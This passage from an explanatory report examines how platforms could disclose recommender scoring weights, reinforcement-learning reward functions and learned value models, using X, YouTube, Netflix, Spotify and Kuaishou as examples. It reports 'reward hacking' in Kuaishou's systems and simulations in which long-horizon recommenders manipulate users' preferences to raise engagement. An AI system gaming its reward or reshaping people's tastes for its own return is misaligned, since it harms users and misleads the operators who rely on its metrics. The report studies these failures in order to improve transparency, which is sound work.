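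Fourth, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow, so the name "discount for accounts not followed" would be incomplete. A stranger's post needs a score a third higher than a followed author's original post to rank equally. The multipliers combine, so a stranger's second post in the same feed keeps 0.625 × 0.75, or about 47%, of its score and needs more than twice the score of a followed author's first original post.

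The last step makes posts near the top of the list less similar to each other. A setting of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, determines how much weight the original score gets relative to variety.

Advertising can then change the order again. X's default method separates the ranked posts that are safe for advertisers to appear beside from those that are not, and groups the safe ones with advertisements. It may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears beside suitable ones. An advertiser's preferences can therefore affect where a user's post appears even if the score has no term for them, and a platform that explains only the score leaves out this effect.

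Platforms should also disclose the order in which they apply adjustments. If a service raises a new author's post to 15th place and then applies a discount to posts from strangers, the post will end up lower than 15th, but it will stay at 15th if the service applies the discount first.

### Choosing the weights

Publishing a weight does not explain why the platform chose it. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a theoretical paper by Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg, offers three tests for a behaviour that a platform might reward: how well it indicates that the user values the item (value), how hard it is for content producers to fake (strategy), and how much error there is in predicting it (noise). In the paper's model, users do better when a platform puts more weight on behaviours that indicate value and that it can predict accurately. Producers as a group do better when it puts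 more weight on behaviours that indicate value and are hard to fake.

Replies on X do badly on the first test. In the audit by Epstein and colleagues, the posts people replied to hardly matched their own values, while the posts they reposted matched fairly well. On that evidence alone, a platform aiming to reflect those values would give reposts more weight than replies. X may have other reasons for rewarding replies, such as getting people to talk to each other, but readers can only guess at those reasons from the weight.

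The copied link illustrates the second test. Two days after the August release, Foreground Digital advised its readers to write posts that people forward, and argued that nobody can beg for a copied link as they can for a like. X evidently expects people to try, since Mick's list of checks in its code includes one for "copy link bait", meaning posts that ask people to copy the link. Rather than lower the weight of 20 for everyone, X has written code that can cancel the copied-link term for the posts it catches. This preserves the signal from ordinary posts but makes the score depend on how well X detects bait. Narayanan argues that the risk of gaming is no reason for secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and design systems that resist it.

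Noise is easiest to see with rare behaviours. At the invented probabilities above, a million showings would produce 50,000 likes but only 500 copied links, so the model has far fewer copied links to learn from. The large weight on copied links also magnifies errors in predicting them. An error of 0.0005 in the predicted probability of a copied link moves the score by 0.010, as much as an error of 0.02 in the probability of a like.

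Suppose two behaviours measure value equally well and on the same scale, apart from independent random errors. The weighted average with the smallest error weights each behaviour in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its error, so a behaviour whose errors are typically twice as large should get a quarter of the other's weight. Real behaviours don't fit this case neatly, but a company could still report the prediction error for each term, and readers could then ask why a term with large errors has so much influence.

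A signal often does well on one of the three tests and badly on another. A survey answer may track value well and be hard for creators to fake, but it may also be difficult to predict because few people respond. A like is easy to predict, but creators can easily ask for one. Trading these off requires a decision about whose interests count, so the entry for each weight should give the company's reason as well as the number.

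### Keeping up with changes

X's weights changed after August. Mick has tracked them through each release, and although his account is one user's reading of the code, it shows why a platform should publish every change alongside the full table of weights.

| | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copied link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |
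| "Not interested" compared with a like | 86.4 times | 78.7 times |
| "Not interested" compared with a copied link | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Report compared with a like | 468 times | 331 times |

Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts, so readers can learn little from a change in one weight unless they know how the others changed. Mick announced that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty. The penalty did grow relative to the weight on a copied link, but it is smaller relative to the weight on a like than it was in August, because X raised the weight on likes by an even larger proportion. The famous ratio of 468 also went out of date because other weights changed, even though X left the weight on reports the same.

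The penalty for "not interested" rose in four steps, to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. Each of the first two steps increased it by exactly 10%. That pattern looks more like staff adjusting the weight by trial and error than recalculating how much a lack of interest should count. If so, the most informative part of a change log would be the test results that persuaded them to keep each change.

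Public announcements are a poor substitute for such a log. On 20 October Musk announced two changes to the feed. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, presented them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies, yet by early December the weight on a like was higher than in August. The article's description could still be correct if, for example, X had changed its predictions or the way it gathers posts, but users would need a list of the affected settings to know whether it had.

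### What a formula entry should contain

The entry should begin with the complete formula, including terms whose weight is zero and rules that the company has written but switched off. Readers of X's code report different numbers of terms. Foreground Digital lists 20 weights, Mick counts 31 scores, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* refers to about sixty predictions. They may be counting different things on different dates, which is a reason for the platform to publish the list itself.

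For each term, the entry needs a link to the term's label, the prediction's unit and typical value, the share of score variation the term accounts for, and the weight, along with the reason for it, the date it took effect, and any conditions that change it. The entry then lists the later adjustments, including any reordering for advertisements, in the order the software applies them, with a formula for each. It ends with a log that reprints the full table whenever a number changes.

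Here is the part of the invented service's entry that covers its three terms, now that the team has set w to 1. It uses the labels from the sample label entries and treats the terms as unrelated.

| Item | "Finish" | Share | "Worth my time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Probability of watching 80% or three minutes, once started | Probability of sending the video to someone | Probability of answering "yes" in the survey |
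| Weight | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Conditions | None | Falls to 0 if the video asks people to share it | None |
| Typical prediction | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Average contribution | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| SD among competing videos | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Share of score variation | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Reason for the weight | Viewers who finish videos tend to return the next day | Sharing is rare and brings in new viewers | Some viewers finish videos that they later regret |
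| In force since | 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 | 12 October 2026; previously 0 |

The survey accounts for only 5% of the variation in scores, even though it has the same weight as finishing and adds more to the average score than anything else. The service gets few survey answers, so its model has learned little about which videos a particular viewer would regret and predicts close to 0.58 for almost every video. To have the survey influence the order as much as finishing does, the team would have to raise the survey's weight, w, to 4 or collect enough answers to improve the predictions. Raising the weight is quicker, but it would also multiply the model's errors by four.

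## Describe the reward function of a system trained by reinforcement learning

A scoring formula rates one showing of one video, whereas reinforcement learning also credits each choice of video for what the viewer does later. Two services could publish identical lists of rewards and still produce very different feeds if one counts rewards over the next ten minutes and the other over the next month. The record for a reinforcement learning system therefore needs several numbers that the record for a formula doesn't include.

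### State, action, reward, policy and return

The state is what the system knows when it has to choose, such as the viewer's history, the time of day and the device. The action is the item it shows. The reward is the number it receives once the viewer has responded, and the policy is the rule that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions with a high return, which is the total reward from that choice onwards:

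return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of later steps that count. Together, all the steps that count make up an episode.

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, give a complete example. They work at AI VK in Moscow and trained a music recommender on a public dataset with this reward:

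reward = (1 if the listener likes the track) + 0.1 × (share of the track played)

The discount factor is 0.9 per track, and an episode is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. Readers can calculate from this that an endless run of tracks played in full but never liked earns 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, which adds up to 1, the same as a single like. The reward never falls below zero, so the system receives no penalty for a track that the listener skips immediately. If a recommendation leads someone to search for more by the same artist, the episode ends and the recommendation gets no credit for what follows. Matveev and colleagues tested the system only on logged data and simulated responses, so nobody knows how real listeners would react to it.

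### How far ahead the system looks

Suppose the invented service can show item A, which earns 1 now and nothing later, or item B, which earns 0.6 now and 0.2 in each of the viewer's next five sessions. A's return is always 1. B's return is

0.6 + 0.2 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)

| Discount factor per session | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

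The order reverses when the sum in brackets equals 2, which happens at a discount factor of about 0.71. The team could therefore switch the service from A to B by changing the discount factor, without changing any reward value.

The length of the episode can also reverse the order. At a discount factor of 0.9, B has the higher return only if the episode includes at least three later sessions. With two, its return is 0.94. If the episode ends when the viewer closes the app, B's return is 0.6 whatever the discount factor.

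The entry also has to give the discount factor's unit. A factor of 0.9 per video discounts later rewards far more steeply than 0.9 per session. If a session has 20 videos, 0.9 per video amounts to about 0.12 per session, and B is worth only 0.63. Companies should also explain why they chose the number, because engineers may choose it for technical convenience. A YouTube team, for example, explained that it discounted later rewards to make its training estimates less erratic.

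Finally, the service has to decide which of the system's choices get credit for a later reward. Say a viewer watches 20 videos one evening and comes back the next day, which earns a reward of 5. If every choice gets credit for all later rewards, all 20 videos benefit, including the dull one that made the viewer close the app. Many of these errors cancel out over millions of evenings, but a video that usually appears beside better ones may keep some of the credit that should go to them. The service could instead credit only the last video of the evening, but that would favour cliffhangers.

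### YouTube: the same reward, different recommendations

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example from a large platform, a YouTube policy that chose among millions of videos. It was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked what they proposed. The reward reflected "different user activities", and a recommended video that nobody clicked earned zero. Because the return covered only the next 4 to 10 hours, the system could learn that a video led to several hours of viewing, but not that it made people give up on YouTube a month later. Chen and colleagues did not publish the activities, their values or the discount factor.

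"Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System", a paper on YouTube's recommender, discloses much more about the training data than about the reward function. The policy learned from logs of recommendations made by earlier systems, and those logs hold no responses to videos that the earlier systems never showed. The paper illustrates the problem with a simulation of ten items, whose rewards rise from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old system favours the worst items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. A policy that learns from these logs without correction shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. As a result, the best item gets only 4.5% of the recommendations, while items 5 and 6 get 13.6% each.

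To correct for this, engineers multiply each logged example by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old system's. If the new policy would show a video 10% of the time and the old system showed it 1% of the time, each logged viewing counts ten times. In the simulation, the corrected policy learns to choose item 10 every time. But when the old system rarely showed an item, the weight can become very large, and one lucky viewing can dominate the training. YouTube therefore capped the weights at about 20. When the team raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%.

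Chen and colleagues used the same reward function for both groups in every live test, yet the recommendations changed. Adding the correction nearly tripled the share of proposed videos that the old system didn't favour. People watched 0.53% more videos, with no significant change in viewing time. The team then adjusted the method to account for YouTube showing many videos at once, and viewing time rose by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains can't simply be added together, because each new version became the baseline for the next test.

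A change log that covered only the reward would have recorded none of this. The entry should therefore describe the logs, the systems that produced them, any correction and any cap. The tests also don't show whether a longer horizon helped anyone, since none of them compared it with a shorter one.

### Netflix and Spotify: building the future into the reward

Netflix ultimately wants its members to stay, but training on retention alone is impractical. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the proxy rewards the company uses instead. A simple one might combine whether a member played a show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. The paper treats recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, a simpler form of reinforcement learning in which every episode has one step, so there are no later rewards to discount.

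Although each episode has only one step, the reward includes outcomes that happen later, such as whether a member finishes a series, which may take weeks. Netflix doesn't want to wait that long to retrain the policy, so it predicts whether the member will finish and puts the prediction into the reward. A reader who knew only that episodes have one step could wrongly conclude that the system is optimized for nothing beyond the next click. For each term of the reward, the entry should therefore state whether it is an observed response or a prediction, and how accurate the predictions are.

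Pan and colleagues also describe how such proxies fail. An improved model can score higher on the proxy reward on past data but then do worse on long-term satisfaction in a live test. Netflix then refines the proxy and tries again. Because it routinely changes the reward this way, an undated description could be out of date within months.

The aim needs careful wording. Pan and colleagues refer to satisfaction, while *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes plays and thumbs as proxies for long-term retention. Satisfaction and retention usually occur together, but someone who forgets to cancel a subscription counts as retained without being satisfied.

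*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker built on a large language model. Separate reward models weight each past viewing in training, much as YouTube's old model weighted clicks by watch time. Suppose members in some situation start the next episode of a series 80% of the time and a game 20% of the time. If the reward models weight the episode at 0.5 and the game at 2, the ranker learns to score them equally, because 0.8 × 0.5 equals 0.2 × 2.

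Some of the rewards in Netflix's ranker estimate whether a viewing will bring members back or lead them to explore more of the catalogue. Others rebalance films, games, live events and podcasts to meet business objectives. If Netflix told its members only that it trains the ranker for their long-term satisfaction, it would leave out the second group. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the core metric rose by 0.006%, which was statistically significant at that scale. But the test replaced the entire ranker, so it doesn't show what the rewards contributed.

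GenRec uses rewards but, strictly speaking, not reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found in early experiments that reinforcement learning brought further gains but took too many resources to train. A disclosure rule that applied only to "systems trained by reinforcement learning" would therefore miss GenRec's rewards. The term also doesn't guarantee that a system maximises long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec, which took its reward from a trained model, learns to agree with that model instead.

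Spotify has tested a much longer horizon. The system described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) optimizes podcast recommendations for what listeners do over 60 days, which it estimates from signals that arrive sooner. In a live test, the number of active days over the 60-day period rose by 7% per recommendation shown, and listening time rose by more than 10%. Listeners made slightly fewer discoveries, so a company that judged the system by discoveries would have counted the test as a small loss.

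Penalties deserve the same detail as rewards. Wood, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast & Slow for a Personalized Notification System*, explain how Netflix chooses the number of notifications each member gets. The system picks a weekly plan from about 100 combinations of emails and push messages by maximising

utility = (weighted sum of predicted rewards) − (cost of the messages)

People rarely complain or opt out, so the predicted harm of one more message was close to zero, and Netflix's model drifted towards sending as many as it could. To stop this, Netflix added a fixed penalty for each message and tuned its size by experiment.

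The number of messages the system sends depends on the further penalty it subtracts for each one. In an invented example, suppose a member's first message of the week adds 0.10 to the predicted reward, the second 0.06, the third 0.04, the fourth 0.03 and the fifth 0.02, and each adds 0.001 in predicted annoyance. Without the further penalty, the system sends all five. With a penalty of 0.025 it stops after four, and with a penalty of 0.035 after three. Wood and colleagues published neither the penalty nor the weights. They call the result one of their "largest production metric lifts to date" but give no figure.

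### Rewarding a change in what people want

A system with a long horizon can raise its return by changing a viewer's tastes, a strategy that training with a short horizon would not favor. Suppose a viewer finishes 50% of gardening videos and 30% of gossip videos, but after ten gossip videos comes to like them and finishes 80%. The service gives a reward of 1 for each finished video, and the episode never ends.

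| Discount factor per video | Return from gardening | Return from gossip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 75 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the system loses more reward on the ten poor videos than it gains from the new taste. At 0.99, it gets more reward by showing gossip until the viewer wants it. Nobody at the company has to intend this, and the system can learn it without a concept of a preference, as long as its logs show that such sequences lead to more reward. The reward also doesn't distinguish a harmful change from a welcome one. If the videos were about chamber music, many people would say that the service had broadened the viewer's taste.

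*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on simulated users. The researchers represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and made users with preferences in some directions more predictable, and so easier to engage. They trained a short-sighted recommender and a long-horizon one. They also trained versions of both that earned extra reward for items the user would have liked under their original preferences or under those they would have developed with a random recommender, which the paper calls "natural" preferences. The table gives the average total engagement over 1,000 simulated runs, valued under each set of preferences.

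| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, adjusted | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, adjusted | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The plain long-horizon system scored highest when judged by users' final preferences and lowest when judged by their initial ones. A company that measured only engagement would have launched it. But the adjusted long-horizon system scored best on both of the other measures, so a long horizon need not cause harm if the reward accounts for changes in preference. Carroll and colleagues describe the adjusted system's loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

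This is evidence that the incentive can exist, but only weak evidence about real platforms. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the system would act on the incentive, and they acknowledge that many real settings may differ. Their simulated users follow an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The benchmark is also debatable, since a random recommender is not a natural influence on people. A real company would also have to estimate preferences, because it can't observe them. In the simulation, estimates from a learned model ranked the systems in the right order but overrated the worst one, giving the plain long-horizon system a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

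In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a recommender showed people a cue that they would like or dislike a song, and the cue shifted the rating they gave after hearing it. Dislike cues lowered ratings more when people trusted the system. This shows that real people's stated preferences can shift, though the experiment measured this only over minutes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) is a mathematical model in which opinions drift from where they began under a fixed recommendation policy, but return if users click less often. Because the drift also depends on how users behave, a company can't predict it from its reward function alone.

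*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the campaign revealed a demand for celebrity content that the recommender had not been meeting. People's responses entered the training data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content.

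On this account, the platform discovered a taste that people already had rather than creating one. Discovering a taste and creating one can look much the same in a viewing log, so any claim or denial of manipulation calls for caution. The experiment also gives companies a practical reason to record temporary boosts and campaigns in the reward entry, because their effects can persist through the training data after they end.

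None of these studies compares, on a live platform, the long-term tastes of people who use a long-horizon recommender with those of people who use a short-horizon one. A company could do this by giving two random groups of users recommenders with different discount factors for several months, then looking at what each group searches for unprompted.

### A Reward Report for the video service

A template already exists for most of this information. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a document that would record what a learning system optimises, alongside existing documentation for models and datasets. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues turned the proposal into a form with six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and system maintenance. They intend it for any system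 that a company keeps retraining on its users' responses, so it would cover GenRec. They consider the change log the main difference from other documentation, because each new report has to explain what the company has learned since the last one.

Suppose the invented service has added a candidate generator trained by reinforcement learning. The scoring formula still ranks the generator's candidates. The main fields might read as follows.

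| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and dates | Generator for the home feed; in use since 9 November 2026 |
| Goal | Bring viewers back over their next five sessions; replaces a model that predicted only the next finish |
| Measures in the reward | Finish: +1. Return the next day: +5. "Not interested": −4 |
| Typical reward per session | Finishes 8.8 (20 videos started, 44% finished); next-day return 3.0; "not interested" −0.4 |
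| Reason for the scaling | Returns should supply about a quarter of the positive reward |
| Measures outside the reward | "Worth my time" survey, because only 1 viewing in 50,000 gets an answer; share of viewing on each person's main topic |
| Known failures | Cliffhangers can earn the return reward without pleasing anyone |
| People affected | Viewers; creators whose videos the generator does or doesn't propose |
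| Recourse | Viewers can clear their history or turn the generator off |
| Discount and episode | 0.9 per session, no discount within a session; current session and the next five |
| Credit | Each proposed video that the viewer sees gets all later rewards in the episode; videos found by search get none |
| Data and limits | 30 days of logs, 95% from the previous generator and 5% from randomised recommendations; importance weights capped at 20 |
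| Evaluation | Four-week live test: next-day returns up 0.8%; survey "yes" answers down from 58% to 56% |
| Review | Every three months, after any change to the fields above, or if "yes" answers fall below 55% |
| Change log | 9 November 2026: discount factor raised from 0.5 (trial version) to 0.9, because the trial favoured one-off clips over series |

The template's most useful question may be why a measure is not in the reward. In this system, the survey has a weight of 1 in the scoring formula but is not used to choose the candidates. The two-point fall in "yes" answers suggests that the generator is bringing people back with videos that fewer of them think are worth their time. Someone who had read only the formula entry would have expected "yes" answers to rise.

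The form also has gaps. It has a field for the "planning horizon" but no separate line for the discount factor or the rule for assigning credit, and caps would go under a question about engineering tricks. A company could write "long-term engagement" in the relevant boxes and call the report complete. The service's entries are informative mainly because they contain numbers and units, so a regulator that adopted the template should require both.

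Some effects will appear only after the company has filed its first report. Gilbert and colleagues use the term exogenous feedback for changes that a system causes in the world around it. Once creators notice that the generator favours videos that bring people back the next day, they may start cutting their stories into daily parts. The feed could then fill up with serials even if the reward, the discount factor and the policy's code all stayed the same. The company should record this change in the next edition of the report and state whether it still considers a next-day return worth five finished videos.

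## Explain a value model that was itself learned

The invented service can publish its weights after every change because its staff set them by hand. Some platforms instead use a neural network that learns from past behaviour how to combine many predicted outcomes into one score. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has described several such systems in detail. Its papers show how much of a learned value model a company can still publish, and what an auditor can learn only by testing the model.

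### Kuaishou's preference score

Kuaishou's recommendations have to serve hundreds of goals set by users, creators and the platform, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The company's engineers used to combine the main predictions in hand-tuned formulas. For OneRec, which generates recommendations with a single model, they trained a network to output a preference score, or P-Score, between 0 and 1.

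The network has a branch for each outcome, such as a click, a long view or a like, and each branch learns to predict its own outcome. The final layers take the branches' internal numbers, along with descriptions of the user and the video, and produce the P-Score. Nobody has a record of the correct P-Score for a viewing, so Kuaishou trains the score p on all the outcomes at once:

penalty = Σ wₖ × [−yₖ ln p − (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − p)]

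yₖ is 1 if outcome k happened and 0 if it didn't, and wₖ is a loss weight that the engineers adjust. The loss applies the usual cross-entropy penalty to the same score once for each outcome. If a viewer finishes a video but doesn't share it, the "finish" term raises p and the "share" term lowers it.

Simple calculus gives the point where these pulls balance. If qₖ is the true probability of outcome k, the average penalty is lowest at

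p = Σ wₖqₖ / Σ wₖ

This is a weighted average. With loss weights of 1 for finishing, 10 for sharing and 1 for the survey, video A would get (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30)/12 = 0.092 and video B would get 0.100, which puts them in the same order as the invented service's formula does at w = 1. In theory, Kuaishou's network therefore relearns a weighted sum whose weights are the loss weights. Kuaishou did not publish the loss weights, but it could list them in a short table.

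That table would not tell a reader what the trained network does, because a real network only approximates the average. The difference may be visible in Kuaishou's own figures. When OneRec generated 1,024 candidate videos instead of 8, the average P-Score rose from 0.081 to 0.386, almost fivefold. Of the five predictions published beside it, the chance of a comment grew most, by a factor of about 2.5. An average of those five with fixed positive weights could not have grown by more than that. Outsiders can't tell whether the score includes outcomes that Kuaishou didn't list, the network departed from the average, or picking the highest scores from a larger batch picked out the network's overestimates.

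The P-Score affects the feed in two ways. During training, OneRec generates 512 videos for each user in a small sample, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to generate the high-scoring ones. When OneRec serves videos, the reward model can also select the best of those OneRec has generated. Kuaishou compared OneRec with its old system for a week, using 5% of traffic.

| Change in the main app | OneRec alone | OneRec with selection by the reward model |
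|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |
| Shares | +0.27% | +5.90% |

OneRec alone roughly matched the old system on time spent in the app. Nearly all of the improvement came from using the learned P-Score to select recommendations, so a disclosure that mentioned the P-Score only as part of training would leave out its larger effect.

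Kuaishou calls its reward design "very rudimentary". In one test that rewarded only the predicted chance of a view, a change to the training method raised that prediction by more than 5% but time in the app by just 0.04%. Kuaishou blames "slight reward hacking", in which a system raises its reward without achieving what the reward stands for. *OneSearch-V2* (2026) attributes the problem to reward models that fit a narrow part of the historical logs too closely.

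The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) tested a reward that can be described in a few sentences. The reward corrects watch time for video length by comparing each viewing with the same person's earlier viewings of similar-length videos. A viewing earns +1 if it ranks in the top quarter of its training batch by this measure, −1 if the user marks the video as disliked, and 0 otherwise. The next table compares three versions of OneRec-V2 with the original OneRec in the main app.

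| | Learned score | Readable rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |
| Shares | +12.02% | +0.80% | +5.27% |

The readable rule did at least as well as the learned score on time spent in the app, which Kuaishou calls its most important metric, but it increased comments and shares far less. A company that says it needs a learned score should publish a comparison like this one, so that readers can see what it gains by giving up a readable rule.

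### Why no single exchange rate exists

In a weighted sum such as X's, the exchange rate between two predictions is the ratio of their weights. More generally, it is a ratio of partial derivatives. A partial derivative measures how fast the score rises when one prediction rises slightly and the others stay the same. The value of "worth my time" in units of "finish" is

exchange rate = (∂score/∂P(worth)) / (∂score/∂P(finish))

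In the invented service's formula, both weights are 1, so the rate is 1 for every video and every viewer. Now suppose that a network has learned this instead:

score = P(finish) + 10 × P(share) + 2 × P(finish) × P(worth)

The last term rewards videos that people both finish and value. The exchange rate is now 2 × P(finish) / (1 + 2 × P(worth)), so it varies by video.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
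| P(finish) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| P(worth) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Effect of P(worth) on the score | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Effect of P(finish) on the score | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Exchange rate | 0.75 | 0.33 |

One unit of "worth" trades for 0.75 units of "finish" at video A but 0.33 at video B. The rate also varies between viewers. At a P(worth) of 0.5, it is 0.60 for a viewer likely to finish 60% of videos and 0.30 for one likely to finish 30%. The survey therefore counts for twice as much with the first viewer, although nobody at the company decided that it should. This formula fits on one line, but a network with millions of parameters can have a different rate for every viewing and no readable formula.

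Formulas written by hand can have varying rates too. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pantheon*, give an example of the kind Kuaishou used for live streams:

score = (1 + P(click))^α × (1 + P(long view))^β + γ × P(effective view) + …

Anyone who had the formula and its parameters could calculate the rate for any stream. Kuaishou replaced the formula with a network called Pantheon, which OneRec cites as the origin of its P-Score. The rate is much harder to calculate for Pantheon because its inputs are the ranking model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers from which that model calculates its predictions, rather than the predictions themselves. An auditor therefore can't raise P(follow) a little and hold everything else fixed, and two streams with identical predictions can get different scores.

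Kuaishou could have kept the exchange rates well defined by accepting a smaller improvement in ranking. Cao and colleagues also trained a network that took only the predictions as input. On logged data, it achieved about 70% of Pantheon's average improvement over the formula in ranking the streams that people responded to above those they didn't.

It can be reasonable for a learned value model to value the same action differently for different people. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes EMER, the learned value model for Kuaishou's main feed, and reports that new users follow creators at more than twice the rate of the most active users. People also tend to show that they enjoy music by liking or following, but films by watching for longer. A model that gave every follow the same value would be inaccurate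 for some viewers. But a published average can hide very unequal treatment, since an average value of 0.5 could mean 0.5 for everyone, or 0 for half the viewers and 1 for the rest.

EMER also has no fixed loss weights. For each request, it sets an outcome's weight by dividing the previous version's performance on that outcome by the current version's. If the measure for sharing falls from 0.60 to 0.50, sharing gets a weight of 1.2, so training puts more emphasis on it. EMER trains continuously on more than ten billion requests a day, so any list of weights or exchange rates needs to state the time as well as the date.

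To cover videos that users never saw, He and colleagues also train EMER to agree with the ranking model's predictions, so EMER inherits the errors in those predictions. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tested a correction for biased satisfaction labels on EMER. Agreement between EMER's ranking and the predicted chance of a follow rose from 0.684 to 0.724, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The gain suggests that the bias was large enough to matter, though the score still measures agreement with a prediction rather than with actual follows.

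### What staff can explain

Questioning the engineers may not get a regulator round these difficulties. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations. None of the organisations reported using algorithms designed to explain a model's output. Staff mostly looked for faults by hand, for example by checking the recommendations shown to a few users. One interviewee doubted that the team had a way to catch everything that could go wrong.

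Many of these teams were small, and two of the organisations did not personalise news at all, so the findings may not apply to a large video platform. The ten practitioners in *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) worked on recommendations at a big Chinese commerce platform. One called it "complicated to explain how a specific recommendation is generated", because the system has several stages. Another worried that a more transparent model would be less accurate. Both described drawbacks or difficulties of explaining recommendations, but neither said that staff can't do it.

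Lost records may be a more ordinary obstacle. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommenders at seven big technology companies. About half had trouble reusing fairness measures that colleagues had developed, because the reasons behind the code had been lost. The same loss would do more damage with a learned value model, because its code contains fewer of the decisions.

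None of these studies asked staff to explain a learned value model, so the evidence that they couldn't is indirect. Some evidence also suggests that testing can partly replace explanation. In *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), several practitioners were comfortable with models they could not interpret, as long as they could experiment on them and kept careful records of each version.

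### Publish what people still decide

A company that uses a learned score can still disclose more than it might admit. It can start by publishing the outcomes, their label definitions and the loss weights. If software sets the loss weights, the company can publish the rule the software follows. EMER's rule for this fits on one line. So does its rule for comparing videos by what users did, which ranks several kinds of positive response above one kind, and one kind above none. Under that comparison rule, a like and a share together outrank a follow alone, which is a value judgement that readers can understand and dispute.

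Pantheon searches for its loss weights automatically. A new model replaces the current one only if it ranks better on every objective. If it falls short, the software slightly raises the weight of the objective with the largest gap and tries again. People still choose the objectives. The seven that Cao and colleagues report as most important are all behaviours, such as following, liking and long viewing. If a survey answer isn't among the objectives, it can get worse without preventing a new model from replacing the current one.

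The measure a company uses to judge the learned score can also contain weights. For tuning the older kind of formula, Cao and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on long views has a weight of 5 and accuracy on clicks a weight of 2, both based on "expert knowledge". *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) adds up the accuracy measures for five outcomes. This is also a choice of weights, because it counts an improvement on clicks exactly as much as the same improvement on follows.

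People also adjust the score afterwards. Kuaishou found that OneRec showed more videos from accounts that mass-produce recycled viral clips. It set a target share for these videos and multiplied their P-Scores by a factor below 1 whenever their share exceeded the target. The videos' exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. Kuaishou did not publish the target or the factor, although each is a single number that a person chose.

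The type of network is also a design choice. *UMRE* (2025) combines predictions with monotonic functions, which never fall when their input rises. This can guarantee that a higher predicted chance of a like never lowers a video's score, though it doesn't set the size of the effect. One competing model is a weighted sum with weights learned from data, so it still has a weight table.

### Sample exchange rates and compare pairs

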